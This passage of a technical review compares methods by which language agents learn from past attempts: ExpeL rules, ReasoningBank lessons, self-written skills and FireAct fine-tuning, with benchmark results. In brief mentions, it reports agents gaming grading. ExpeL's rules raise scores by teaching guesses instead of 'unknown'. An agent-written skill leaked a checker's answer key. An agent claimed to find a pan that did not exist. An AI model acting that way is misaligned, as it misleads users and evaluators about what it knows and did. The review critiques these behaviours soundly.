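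Each type has only about two dozen tasks, so differences of a few points mean little, but the lamp tasks are still instructive. In one of them, the plain agent found a mug and tried to examine it, with no effect. It turned on a lamp without holding the mug, then tried and failed to open the mug, look inside it, lift it and move it. The ExpeL agent solved the task by picking up the mug, walking to a lamp and turning it on. The game requires the agent to be holding the object when the lamp goes on, which is hard to guess from common sense. One of ExpeL's rules is to interact physically with an item that has to be examined, but the agent with rules alone still scored 0%, whereas a worked example shows the exact actions.

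Other rules may have changed what the agent did. When it had to cool a pan, the plain agent searched countertops, cabinets and drawers, claimed to have found a pan that wasn't there, and failed. The ExpeL agent started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one. Zhao and colleagues suggest the rule about typical use may have influenced this, but they identified that rule by reading the trajectory afterwards, so this is a guess about the cause.

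One HotpotQA rule is that, after several failed searches, the answer may be in results the agent has already seen. When asked which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" led to victory in 1939, the plain agent answered that no information was available. The ExpeL agent went back over its earlier results, saw that they mentioned only one player, and correctly guessed that the answer was that player's team, the Oklahoma Sooners.

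HotpotQA gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess always scores at least as well as "unknown". Some of ExpeL's gain probably comes from learning to guess. An agent that answers real users would learn the same habit from the same success signal, and its guesses could do harm.

### ExpeL's rerun of Reflexion

Zhao and colleagues also ran Reflexion on their test tasks with the same model. On HotpotQA it reached 40% after three retries, against 39% for ExpeL with one attempt. The ALFWorld results also cover an ExpeL agent that can retry:

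| ALFWorld | First attempt | 1 retry | 2 retries | 3 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with Reflexion | 40.3% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 54.4% |
| ExpeL with past successes only, plus Reflexion | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 60.4% |
| ExpeL plus Reflexion | 59.0% | 60.4% | 63.4% | 64.2% |

ExpeL solved six more tasks on its first attempt than Reflexion did with three retries. But ExpeL had already practised on 67 similar tasks, with up to three retries and a success signal on each, while Reflexion had no earlier practice. The comparison is mostly useful for deciding when to collect this feedback. If the success signal is available only in a test environment, practising there first can replace retrying later.

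Retries added 19 tasks to the plain agent's score but only 7 to ExpeL's, so practice and retries seem to fix many of the same failures. The table has no row for plain retries, which would mostly have repeated the first attempt because the team ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks its most likely next word.

The Reflexion score here is far below the 130 of 134 tasks that Shinn and colleagues reported. They used a different model, 12 attempts instead of 4, and a limit of 30 actions instead of 20. Baseline scores can easily differ this much between papers, so a comparison is useful only if the same team ran both methods under the same limits.

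### Carrying rules to a different benchmark

In FEVER, an agent uses Wikipedia to mark claims as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules from HotpotQA and a few solved FEVER examples, and asked it to condense the rules into a short paragraph of advice for the new task. The agent had no past successes on FEVER to retrieve, so its prompt used the standard hand-written examples.

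Accuracy rose from 63% with ReAct to 70% with the paragraph. When GPT-4 wrote the paragraph without seeing any FEVER examples, accuracy was 65%.

The two tasks are similar, since the agent uses the same Wikipedia search tool for both. The experiment also has no control in which GPT-4 writes advice from the FEVER examples without the HotpotQA rules. Some of the advice is sensible but generic, such as refining a search that fails. The FEVER prompt made the advice mandatory, while the HotpotQA prompt offered the rules only as references. Some of the 7 points may come from GPT-4's general knowledge of fact-checking or from the firmer wording.

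### What the gains depend on

Zhao and colleagues varied how they produced the rules, using HotpotQA, and how they chose the examples, using ALFWorld.

| HotpotQA | Success | ALFWorld | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28% | ReAct | 40% |
| Rules written by people | 32% | Random past successes | 42.5% |
| Rules extracted by gpt-3.5-turbo | 32% | Successes with similar reasoning steps | 48.5% |
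| Rules extracted with reflections added | 29% | Successes at similar tasks (standard ExpeL) | 59% |
| Standard ExpeL | 39% | | |

ExpeL's results on HotpotQA depend heavily on who or what extracts the rules. The agent scored 31% when given only past successes as examples. If the other versions kept those examples, as the paper's description suggests, then rules from gpt-3.5-turbo and from people each added about one point, while GPT-4's rules added eight. ExpeL's gain on question answering therefore comes partly from having a stronger model than the agent's own write the rules. A team whose agent already runs on the best available model would probably gain less.

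GPT-4's knowledge doesn't explain the whole gain, though. When the extractor saw only the hand-written examples, not practice attempts, the resulting agent did no better than ReAct. Rules from practice without retries did better, and rules from practice with Reflexion retries did best. Retries produce more successes, as well as the fail/success pairs.

Adding the agent's reflections to the extraction lowered the score from 39% to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that made-up explanations in the reflections misled GPT-4. Reflexion's notes often name the wrong cause of a failure, as the mug and "'Allo 'Allo!" examples showed. A wrong note wastes one retry in Reflexion, but a wrong rule in ExpeL goes into the prompt for every later task. It seems safer to have the extractor compare the trajectories without the reflections.

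The people who wrote rules by hand studied the agent's practice attempts and listed ten corrections, such as not repeating a search or inventing new actions. One team's attempt on 100 questions doesn't show that models generally write better rules than people do.

Randomly chosen examples did almost no good, even though they were the agent's own successes. The fixed hand-written examples worked better, reaching 50% when combined with rules. A random success usually comes from the wrong type of chore, which fits the earlier finding that the ALFWorld scores of ReAct agents depend on how closely the examples resemble the task. Anyone building an experience pool should work on retrieval as well as on collecting successes.

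### Lessons without reference answers: ReasoningBank

ExpeL learns in a separate practice phase and then stops. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, let the agent go on learning while it works. Tasks arrive one at a time, nobody supplies reference answers, and the memory starts empty. After each task:

1. A language model reads the trajectory and judges whether it succeeded.
2. If the verdict is success, the model writes down why the approach worked. If it is failure, the model writes down the cause and how to prevent it. It can write up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
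3. The program adds the lessons to the store. It never merges or deletes any.
4. For the next task, the program finds the most similar past task and puts its lessons in the prompt.

A failure doesn't need a matching success here, so the agent can learn from tasks that it never solved.

In one shopping task, the user asks for the date of their first purchase on the site. An agent without memory looked only at recent orders and gave the wrong date. The agent with memory had a lesson about looking through the full order history and found the right date.

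The main test was WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. Ouyang and colleagues ran 684 of its tasks and compared ReasoningBank with two other kinds of memory: Synapse, which stores whole trajectories, and AWM, which stores common workflows from successful ones.

| Model | No memory | Whole trajectories | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
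| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for an agent to fix, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%. On WebArena, an agent using ReasoningBank used only about 4% more tokens per task than one without memory, because it finished in fewer steps.

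The evidence that lessons transfer between websites is weaker. On the 29 WebArena tasks that involve several sites, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 10.3% to 13.8%, a gain of one task. On Mind2Web tasks from an unfamiliar domain, the share of tasks with every step correct rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Ouyang and colleagues studied the method more closely on the 187 shopping tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent scored 39.0% without memory and 46.5% with lessons from successes only. Adding lessons from failures raised the score to 49.7%, a gain of six tasks. Adding failures to the workflow memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, since it had no way to treat a failed attempt as a warning.

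ReasoningBank's judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping trajectories. In simulations with judges of 70% to 90% accuracy, the agent's success rate hardly changed, though perfect labels gave the best result. This is compatible with the finding of Huang and colleagues that models do badly when they decide for themselves whether to change an answer, because ReasoningBank's judge never changes the current answer. A wrong verdict produces a misleading lesson that may come up again in a later task, where the agent can ignore it.

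The agent's score fell as its prompt included lessons from more past tasks, from 49.7% with one task to 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. ExpeL puts its entire list of rules into every prompt. That may be harmless with 13 to 20 general rules, but a store that grows with every task needs a way to select which lessons to include.

Comparing several attempts at the same task, as ExpeL does with its pairs, also helped here. Ouyang and colleagues had the agent attempt each shopping task five times and had a model pick the best attempt. This reached 42.2% without memory, 52.4% when the model drew lessons from each attempt separately, and 55.1% when it compared the five attempts before writing any lessons.

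These tests did not include ExpeL. The results support its general approach, with newer models and without reference answers, but they don't show which of the two methods is better.

### Rules from an agent that has not practised

Since 2025, many agents have used "skills", which are folders with an instruction file and sometimes scripts or reference material. An agent reads a skill when it seems relevant to the task. A skill serves much the same purpose as an ExpeL insight, but it is longer and usually covers one kind of work.

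Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much skills help on 87 professional tasks, such as flood analysis and fixing security holes, with automatic checks of the results. Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of these combinations, they also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself:

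| Agent program and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agent's own skills lowered its score by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills, while the human skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The loss was much smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives that older figure as 1.3 points, and it is still cited.

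This result is only weak evidence against ExpeL's claim that a model can write useful rules for an agent, because the agent in this experiment hadn't practised. In one session the model read the task and wrote the skills, and in a fresh session it tried to solve the task with them. In the writing session, it was told not to solve the task directly and received no success signal or trajectories, so it could only write down what it had learned in training or could find by inspecting the files.

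The closest match in ExpeL is the version that extracted rules from the hand-written examples alone, and it didn't help either. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found a similar result on investment tasks. Its agents wrote one to three skill documents before answering, within the same episode, and the average score rose only from 0.366 to 0.371. Skills written by people raised it to 0.528, although these came with financial software that the other agents didn't have. All three results suggest that a model gains little from writing its own advice before it has tried anything, but they don't show whether it gains from writing down what it learned by trying.

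Li and colleagues also looked at why the agent-written skills failed, by reading a small sample of trajectories chosen for their extreme results:

- Most of the sampled Codex and Gemini agents never opened the skills. Ten of 12 trajectories don't mention them at all.
- Writing sometimes got in the way of the work. In one Claude Code run, the writing session produced a correct 3D file, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task. The run ended before the solving session produced anything.
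- Some skills contained confident mistakes. One stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and supplied a script that converted the units. The solving agent ran the script without question, and its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The checker at the time rejected it, though a later version accepts the millimetre reading.
- The clearest success was a leak. The writing session had listed the exact components to fix and the labels that the checker would look for, so the skill was an answer key for that one task.

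If most Codex and Gemini agents never read their skills, the skills can't have caused those agents' failures, so part of the 11-point loss is unexplained. Missing runs can explain at most about one point of it for Codex and three for Gemini. The result is good evidence that this way of producing skills doesn't work, but weaker evidence that the advice itself was harmful.

The gain from human skills is probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because reviewers rejected benchmark tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality.

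ExpeL avoids some of these problems. Its rules go straight into the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to find them, and the extractor can base rules on the facts it gets from comparing a failed attempt with a successful one. A pair containing the correct units would have contradicted the millimetre rule.

### Skills from real attempts in 2026

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, built an agent that writes skills as it works. If no stored skill fits, the agent creates one, which the system checks before storing. A skill that includes code may come with tests, which it must pass. For other skills, the system relies on trial runs in an isolated environment and on feedback from the run that produced the skill. The agent also keeps notes on how each skill performed in later use and revises skills that fail.

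On 75 tasks from the benchmark of Li and colleagues, with GPT-5.5, this agent scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with skills it had created and 59.67% with skills written by people. Codex, running on the same model, also improved with skills it created in this study, but in the experiment above its own skills lowered its score by 11.3 points. The method of creating skills evidently matters a lot, even with the same model and largely the same tasks.

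The 6.5-point gain is learning in ExpeL's sense only if the agent's skills came from different tasks than the ones used for scoring. A skill written during a task and reused on that task can contain part of the answer. On the tasks that the agent's skills covered, the agent scored 85.24% with them and 81.17% with the experts' skills. The agent's skills may have been better, but leaked answers could also explain the difference.

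Lin and colleagues describe two related systems that start from trajectories. EvoSkill analyses failures, proposes new skills or edits, and keeps only those that improve results on held-out tasks. SkillGen compares successful and failed trajectories and measures the net effect of each skill it writes. Both measure whether the advice helps instead of using votes as ExpeL does. This fixes the main weakness of voting, but it requires extra runs for every candidate rule.

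### Signs of bad rules

Two WebShop rules in ExpeL's list tell the agent to include the price range in its search. In the sample trajectory that Zhao and colleagues print, the ExpeL agent left the price out and still bought the right dress, while the plain agent included the price in its second search. A rule that doesn't change the agent's behaviour takes up space in the prompt and deserves no credit when the agent succeeds.

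ExpeL's HotpotQA list includes the rule "Always double-check your final answer", which a model can write without any practice. The rule about pans is more useful because it corrects a mistake that the agent made.

Exact names, file paths, units or expected outputs in a rule suggest that it is too specific because the extractor copied facts from one task. Such a rule may work on that task but mislead the agent on the next one.

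ExpeL's first rule for HotpotQA tells the agent to exhaust all possible searches before it concludes, but the agent has only seven steps. After several failed searches, the rule also conflicts with another in the same list, which suggests stopping to review earlier results.

Advice can hurt when it is more elaborate than the task requires. In Li and colleagues' tests, even human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of 87 tasks. Some prescribed a heavy method where a simple one would do, some replaced an approach that the model already handled well, and some required a tool that the agent couldn't debug. Short and medium-length skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the longest raised it by 0.7, though only five tasks had skills that long.

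A rule can raise the score by exploiting the grading, as the advice to guess does on HotpotQA. Counting wrong answers separately from answers of "unknown" helps to find such rules. If the rules turn many "unknown" answers into wrong ones, they are making the agent guess.

The direct way to test the rules is to run held-out tasks with and without them, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. A second comparison, worth the extra runs, uses a list of equal length that the same model writes from the task descriptions without seeing any attempts. If that list does as well, the attempts contributed nothing.

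## Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes: FireAct

ExpeL's rules and examples take up room in every prompt. FireAct instead trains lessons into a smaller model's weights, so the agent can work without in-context examples.

### The procedure

Chen and colleagues developed the method on question answering with a single tool, a Google search that returns one short snippet. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4 attempts a set of training questions. Its prompt contains hand-written in-context examples, and an attempt ends after 11 steps at most.
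2. The researchers compare each final answer with the reference answer and keep only the attempts that got it right.
3. They convert these successes to one format, ReAct, whichever prompting method produced them.
4. They fine-tune a smaller model on the converted trajectories.
5. The smaller model answers new questions with the same search tool and no examples in its prompt.

With ReAct, GPT-4 answered 42% of the test questions correctly. At that rate, 500 successes take roughly 1,200 attempts.

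ReAct attempts need no conversion. Chain-of-thought attempts, in which the model reasons in writing and answers without tools, become single-round ReAct trajectories, with the reasoning as the thought and giving the answer as the action. One worked example in GPT-4's prompts asks whom Matt Groening named the "Simpsons" character Milhouse after. In the ReAct version, the agent searches, reads "U.S. president Richard Nixon", and answers in the next round. In the chain-of-thought version, it answers at once from memory. Training on both kinds shows the student that it may search or answer directly.

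FireAct also includes "Reflexion" attempts, in which it asks GPT-4 to reflect at the 6th and 10th rounds if the attempt is long. GPT-4 might write that searching for a film has not helped and that it should search for directors instead. That reflection stays in the trajectory as another thought. Unlike in the method of Shinn and colleagues, GPT-4 gets no second try and no success signal along the way.

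If $a_t$ is the thought and action that GPT-4 wrote in the context $c_t$, fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$$

over the set $D$ of successful trajectories. One can also train the student to predict the search results, though it will never have to write them. Chen and colleagues tried both versions on two small models. With ReAct data alone, the scores differed by 0.2 points, and with mixed data neither version was consistently better.

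### Why copying successes can beat the teacher's average

A student that perfectly copied all of the teacher's attempts would score as well as the teacher. Discarding the failed attempts changes which actions the student copies.

Suppose that the teacher can take action A or action B in some situation. It picks A 60% of the time, and A succeeds 20% of the time. It picks B 40% of the time, and B succeeds 70% of the time. Out of 100 attempts:

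| Action | Attempts | Successes | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 30% |
| B | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100% |

The teacher succeeds 40% of the time. The student is trained only on the 40 successes, so it learns to pick B 70% of the time and succeeds in $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 55\%$ of its attempts.

In general, let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the teacher takes action $a$, $s(a)$ the success rate of that action, and $\bar s$ the teacher's average success rate. Action $a$ then makes up a share $\pi(a)s(a)/\bar s$ of the successes, and the student's success rate is

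$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)\,s(a)}{\bar s}\,s(a) \;=\; \bar s + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\bar s},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ measures how much the success rates of the teacher's choices vary. In the example this gives $0.40 + 0.06/0.40 = 0.55$. If every action works equally well, the variance is zero and filtering gains nothing.

The gain can be larger when the models run at temperature 0. The teacher would then always take A, its more common choice, and succeed 20% of the time. The student would always take B and succeed 70% of the time.

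Filtering cannot teach an action the teacher never took. If a third action, C, would succeed 95% of the time but the teacher never tries it, C appears in none of the trajectories, and the student doesn't learn to choose it. Collecting more attempts from the same teacher doesn't help. An action the teacher tries once in a thousand attempts is nearly as hard to learn, because 500 successes would contain about one example of it.

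Filtering also gains nothing when success depends on the question and not on the action. Suppose the teacher always does the same thing, and 60% of the questions are hard (20% success) and 40% are easy (70% success). The teacher again succeeds 40 times in 100, and easy questions make up 70% of the successes. The student therefore trains mostly on easy questions, and it still scores at most 40%. Running the teacher several times on the same questions can show which case applies. If its attempts at one question sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, depending on what it did, the student can learn something from the filtered examples.

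Lucky attempts also pass the filter. In the example, 30% of the training data shows the worse action. Comparing answers with the reference is a weak filter for yes/no questions, because a pure guess is right half the time.

The calculation assumes that the student copies the teacher perfectly and carries out B as well as the teacher does. A small model does neither, so it can perform worse than the teacher even when the filter works.

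### The 2023 results

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 500 of GPT-4's successful ReAct attempts at HotpotQA questions and tested it on 500 other HotpotQA questions. The scores are the percentage of answers that matched exactly. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code.

| Model | Prompted with ReAct | Fine-tuned | Relative gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
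| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 | 77% | 11.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 | 62% | 13.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.4 | 27.8 | 60% | 10.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 20.8 | 29.0 | 39% | 8.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 | 25% | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 | 25% | 7.8 |

The "77%" in the paper's abstract is the relative gain of the weakest model, which still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong.

The baseline also inflates that gain, because ReAct prompting is a poor way to use a small model. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024), Llama-2-7B scored 16.8 on HotpotQA with ReAct but 21.2 when it answered directly, without any tool. Their questions and search tool differed from FireAct's, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, against the best simple prompt, the gain for Llama-2-7B looks closer to 5 points than 11. For Llama-2-13B, which scored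 24.8 with chain of thought, the gain is still about 10.

No fine-tuned model beat its teacher, GPT-4, on HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored 42.0 with ReAct and 45.0 with chain of thought and no search. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 came within 3 points of GPT-4's ReAct score, a gap about the size of the noise, since each score has a standard error of around 2 points. Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B (34.4) has a similar 3-point lead over the best prompted GPT-3.5 (31.4), so the claim that it outperforms every way of prompting GPT-3.5 is also uncertain.

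Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama and CodeLlama models with LoRA, so the scores probably understate what these models could learn from the same data. When they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B, it scored 30.2 instead of 26.2.

### How many trajectories, and broken searches

GPT-3.5 scored about 35 with 100 trajectories and gained little beyond 200. The Llama models could not learn the ReAct format from 100 or 200. They reached useful scores with 500, and all but one improved further with 1,000. Llama-2-13B with 1,000 trajectories matched GPT-3.5 with 100.

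One plausible reason is that GPT-3.5 already followed formats well, so nearly all of its training data could go towards improving its searches. A weaker model must first learn to write actions that the program can read.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the search tool is unreliable. Each search had a 50% chance of returning nothing in one test, and a 50% chance of returning a random result from an earlier experiment in a second.

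| GPT-3.5 | Normal search | Half return nothing | Half return a random result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with ReAct | 31.4 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 39.2 | 33.6 | 37.2 |

Random search results lowered the fine-tuned agent's score by only 2 points, but the prompted agent's by almost 9. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's successful attempts already included examples of it recovering from useless search results. Six tidy examples in a prompt can't show much of that. The test is mild, though, because an agent that repeats a failed search has an even chance of getting a real answer. A tool that stays broken or is designed to return false answers would be harder to handle.

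### Adding more methods and more tasks

The other two prompting methods added few trajectories: 187 from chain of thought and 47 with reflections, on top of 500 from ReAct. For GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, the results were:

| Training data | Exact match | Average rounds per question |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.4 | 3.2 |
| ReAct and chain of thought | 41.0 | 2.7 |
| ReAct and Reflexion | 38.8 | 3.8 |
| All three | 40.0 | 3.0 |

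The scores are too close to rank, but as expected, the agent searched for fewer rounds after training on examples of direct answers and more rounds after training on examples of long attempts. The best mixture of methods also depended on the model. Using all three was the worst choice for the two smaller CodeLlama models and the best for the largest.

On one question, the agent trained only on ReAct trajectories kept searching for phrases ending in "during the Libyan Civil War" and found nothing useful. The agent also trained on reflections changed the phrase to "during his rule" and found the answer.

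Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent that always chose the best method for each question would score 52.0, and they treat the gap between that and 41.0 as room for improvement. Part of this gap is illusory, because picking the right answer out of several attempts raises the score, just as plain retrying does, even if the agent has no skill in choosing a method.

To test more tasks, FireAct added data from StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that need unstated reasoning, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions. It used Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that a single Google search can't answer, only for testing.

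| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | Bamboogle | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 22.4 | 48.0 | 7.2 | 68.6 |
| Prompted with ReAct | 31.4 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 58.6 |
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA, ReAct only | 39.2 | not reported | 44.0 | not reported |
| Fine-tuned on three tasks, ReAct only | 39.2 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned on three tasks, ReAct and chain of thought | 39.6 | 72.9 | 50.4 | 65.8 |

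Adding two more tasks to the training data neither helped nor hurt performance on HotpotQA and Bamboogle. On StrategyQA, the agent did worse after training on ReAct examples from that task than it had with a prompt. Adding chain-of-thought examples raised its score by 17 points, but it also almost doubled the training data, from 1,344 to 2,470 trajectories, so the gain may not come entirely from the variety of methods.

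On MMLU, every fine-tuned agent scored below GPT-3.5 answering directly without fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions may be too easy to need searching, or that the model may have memorised the answers. In either case, the model wouldn't need to search, so training it to do so wouldn't help.

The Bamboogle figures are less certain than the paper indicates. Its tables give a standard error of about 2.2 points for the fine-tuned models, which is right for 500 questions, but Bamboogle has only 125, so the standard error is about 4.5. The gain from 40.8 to 44.0 after training on HotpotQA amounts to four more correct answers.

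### A 2024 replication with less data

Han and colleagues ran the FireAct procedure as a comparison for their own method, which has an agent search only when it is unsure of its answer. They used two student models, ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B, and tested each on 500 HotpotQA questions and 229 StrategyQA questions. One of Han's co-authors, Ehsan Shareghi, also worked on FireAct.

| Task | Method | ChatGPT | Llama-2-70B |
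|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ReAct prompt, no training | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| HotpotQA | FireAct, 162 trajectories | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| HotpotQA | FireAct, 512 trajectories | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| HotpotQA | Chain of thought, no search | 34.8 | 35.6 |
| StrategyQA | ReAct prompt, no training | 55.5 | 58.1 |
| StrategyQA | FireAct, 283 trajectories | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| StrategyQA | FireAct, 567 trajectories | 64.9 | 64.6 |

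Two models fine-tuned on 162 trajectories both scored 27.8, worse than the same kind of model with a ReAct prompt. With 512 trajectories, ChatGPT beat its ReAct baseline by 2 points, while Llama-2-70B stayed below its own. On StrategyQA, fine-tuning beat ReAct in every case. The agent that searched only when unsure did better than all the fine-tuned ones, scoring 38.2 and 36.4 on HotpotQA. It used its 500 training questions only to set the confidence threshold for searching.

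This is a warning about small datasets, but it isn't a fair test of learning from a stronger model, because the teacher was ChatGPT rather than GPT-4. Han and colleagues ran ChatGPT on 500 training questions and used its 162 successes as the training data. When ChatGPT was the student, it was learning from its own successes, mostly on questions it could already answer. ChatGPT was also no better than Llama-2-70B, with ReAct scores of 32.0 and 32.4 respectively. With GPT-4 as the teacher, Chen and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's score to about 35 using only 100 trajectories.

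Other differences make the comparison less exact. Han and colleagues' agents answered HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia, which takes three kinds of command instead of two. They prompted a version of ChatGPT called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo. The loss of 4 points with 162 trajectories is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is good evidence that this much data didn't help but weak evidence that it did harm.

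### How many successes newer agents need

Recent work uses anywhere from about two hundred trajectories to more than two hundred thousand, depending mostly on how varied the tasks are.

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, trained an agent to help customers with phone faults, in a benchmark where a language model plays the customer. They collected 229 conversations in which Claude Opus 5.5 had solved the customer's problem, trained Qwen3.8-27B on 207 of them with LoRA, and used the other 22 to decide when to stop training. Qwen solved 31 of 114 test tasks before this training and 100 after it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 110.

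Two hundred examples could cover this job because it is so repetitive. Across 1,721 training conversations, Vatsa and Eiers counted only 69 distinct situations in which the agent had to choose its next move. The gain was also possible without fine-tuning. With its thinking mode on and a checklist in its prompt, the same Qwen model solved 105 of the tasks.

Fixing software takes more training examples. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained Qwen 3-32B on attempts by a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to change the code of a single project, the web framework Django. After training on 8,000 trajectories, Qwen fixed 52.2% of the Django bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 51.2% for GLM-4.5-Air. Models trained on other projects didn't reach that level even with 16,000 trajectories.

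The student was also slightly ahead of its teacher on the code of SymPy, a mathematics library, but behind on that of Sphinx, a documentation tool. Shen and colleagues have low confidence in their finding that the student matches the teacher, because the difference is close to the noise between training runs. They expect a student's performance to be largely limited by its teacher's. This fits their comparison of two teachers, in which GLM-4.5-Air and the stronger GLM-4.6 produced equally good students from small datasets, but the weaker teacher's student stopped improving first.

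Other recent agents also used thousands of trajectories. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes a software agent trained on more than 8,000 attempts that had passed the project's tests. *OffSeeker* (2026) used 33,000 filtered attempts for a web research agent.

At the high end, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, trained Qwen3-8B on 264,207 attempts at a wide range of computer tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 such tasks, rose from 2.5% to 12.4%, still far below the 38.2% scored by its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2.

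### Which attempts to keep

FireAct's rule is to keep every success and discard every failure. Recent work challenges both halves of it.

A successful attempt can be a poor training example. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared two training sets drawn from the same pool of about 20,000 attempts. One held 5,000 random successes, and the other held the 5,000 attempts scored highest by a grader that rated how the agent had worked as well as the result. Student models trained on the second set did better at all three model sizes, and the advantage grew with model size. Since both sets were the same size, the choice of attempts must account for the difference.

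Other teams filter successes by hand-written criteria. *Meta-Task* (2026) first keeps the attempts that pass all tests, then has a language model remove those that were too short to teach anything or in which the task files gave away the solution. For *Iris* (2026), a search agent, the team required a correct answer, a minimum number of tool calls and no endless repetition. They also excluded up to 10% of the agent's turns in each trajectory from training, so that the student would not copy bad steps from good attempts. FireAct had no such check, so chance successes like those of action A went into its training data in full.

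The accuracy of the success signal also matters. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compared trajectories that had passed a test program with trajectories that GPT-5.1 had judged successful only by reading them. Student models trained on the tested trajectories did better with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 trajectories.

It is less clear whether failures should be discarded at all. Pi and colleagues' student model scored 12.4% after training on their full dataset and only 5.1% after training on the 83,448 attempts that passed the tests. They conclude that failed attempts teach the student how to recover from errors. But the filter also removed two-thirds of the data, and they did not compare the result with an unfiltered set of the same size. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because training on only the 139,841 attempts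 at tasks built around particular skills, about half of the unfiltered data, also produced 12.4%. The filter may have removed many of the attempts that were most useful for this benchmark.

Shen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. Their teacher model changed some code, wrote a description of the change, and then tried to make the same change from the description alone. They scored the second attempt by the share of the original lines it reproduced. Students trained on perfect reproductions did about as well as students trained on unchecked attempts, at every training-set size up to 7,400 trajectories. The difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.066$), so checking may still have a modest benefit. A low score also doesn't prove that the code was wrong, since there is often more than one way to make a change.

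The calculation with actions A and B suggests a way to reconcile these results. Filtering helps a model learn the choices that separate good attempts from bad ones, but not the skills that both show, such as using the right command format or finding the relevant file. A weak student still has to learn those skills, and a failed attempt may teach them nearly as well as a successful one. Shen and colleagues offer a similar explanation and expect checking to matter more once a model has learned what it can from unchecked attempts.

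The contents of a trajectory can matter more than whether it succeeded. When Shen and colleagues removed the teacher's written reasoning, leaving only its actions, the student's score on SWE-Bench Verified fell from 41% to 23%, slightly below the 24.4% it scored before fine-tuning. Trajectories from a model that hides its reasoning will therefore probably produce a weaker student.

### Signs of too little or too narrow data

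The first thing to check is whether the program can read the model's actions. A student model that often writes malformed commands, as the Llama models did when fine-tuned on 200 or fewer trajectories, is still learning the format, so its score is weak evidence about the method.

If a fine-tuned model scores below the original model with a good prompt, the fix is more data, better data or no fine-tuning. The comparison should include the simplest prompts, because in Han and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, chain-of-thought prompting without search beat fine-tuning on either size of FireAct dataset, for both models.

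Training on half of the data and then on all of it shows whether more data would help. If the score is still climbing, as it was for most Llama models at 1,000 trajectories, the dataset is too small. If the score is low and has stopped rising, fixing the remaining failures probably requires something the teacher's attempts don't contain, and more attempts from the same teacher at the same kind of question won't supply it.

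Narrow training data also affects the agent's habits. It may search for things it already knows, or keep rephrasing one failing search, as the agent did with the Libyan question. It will take about as many steps as its training examples did, whether the question is easy or hard.

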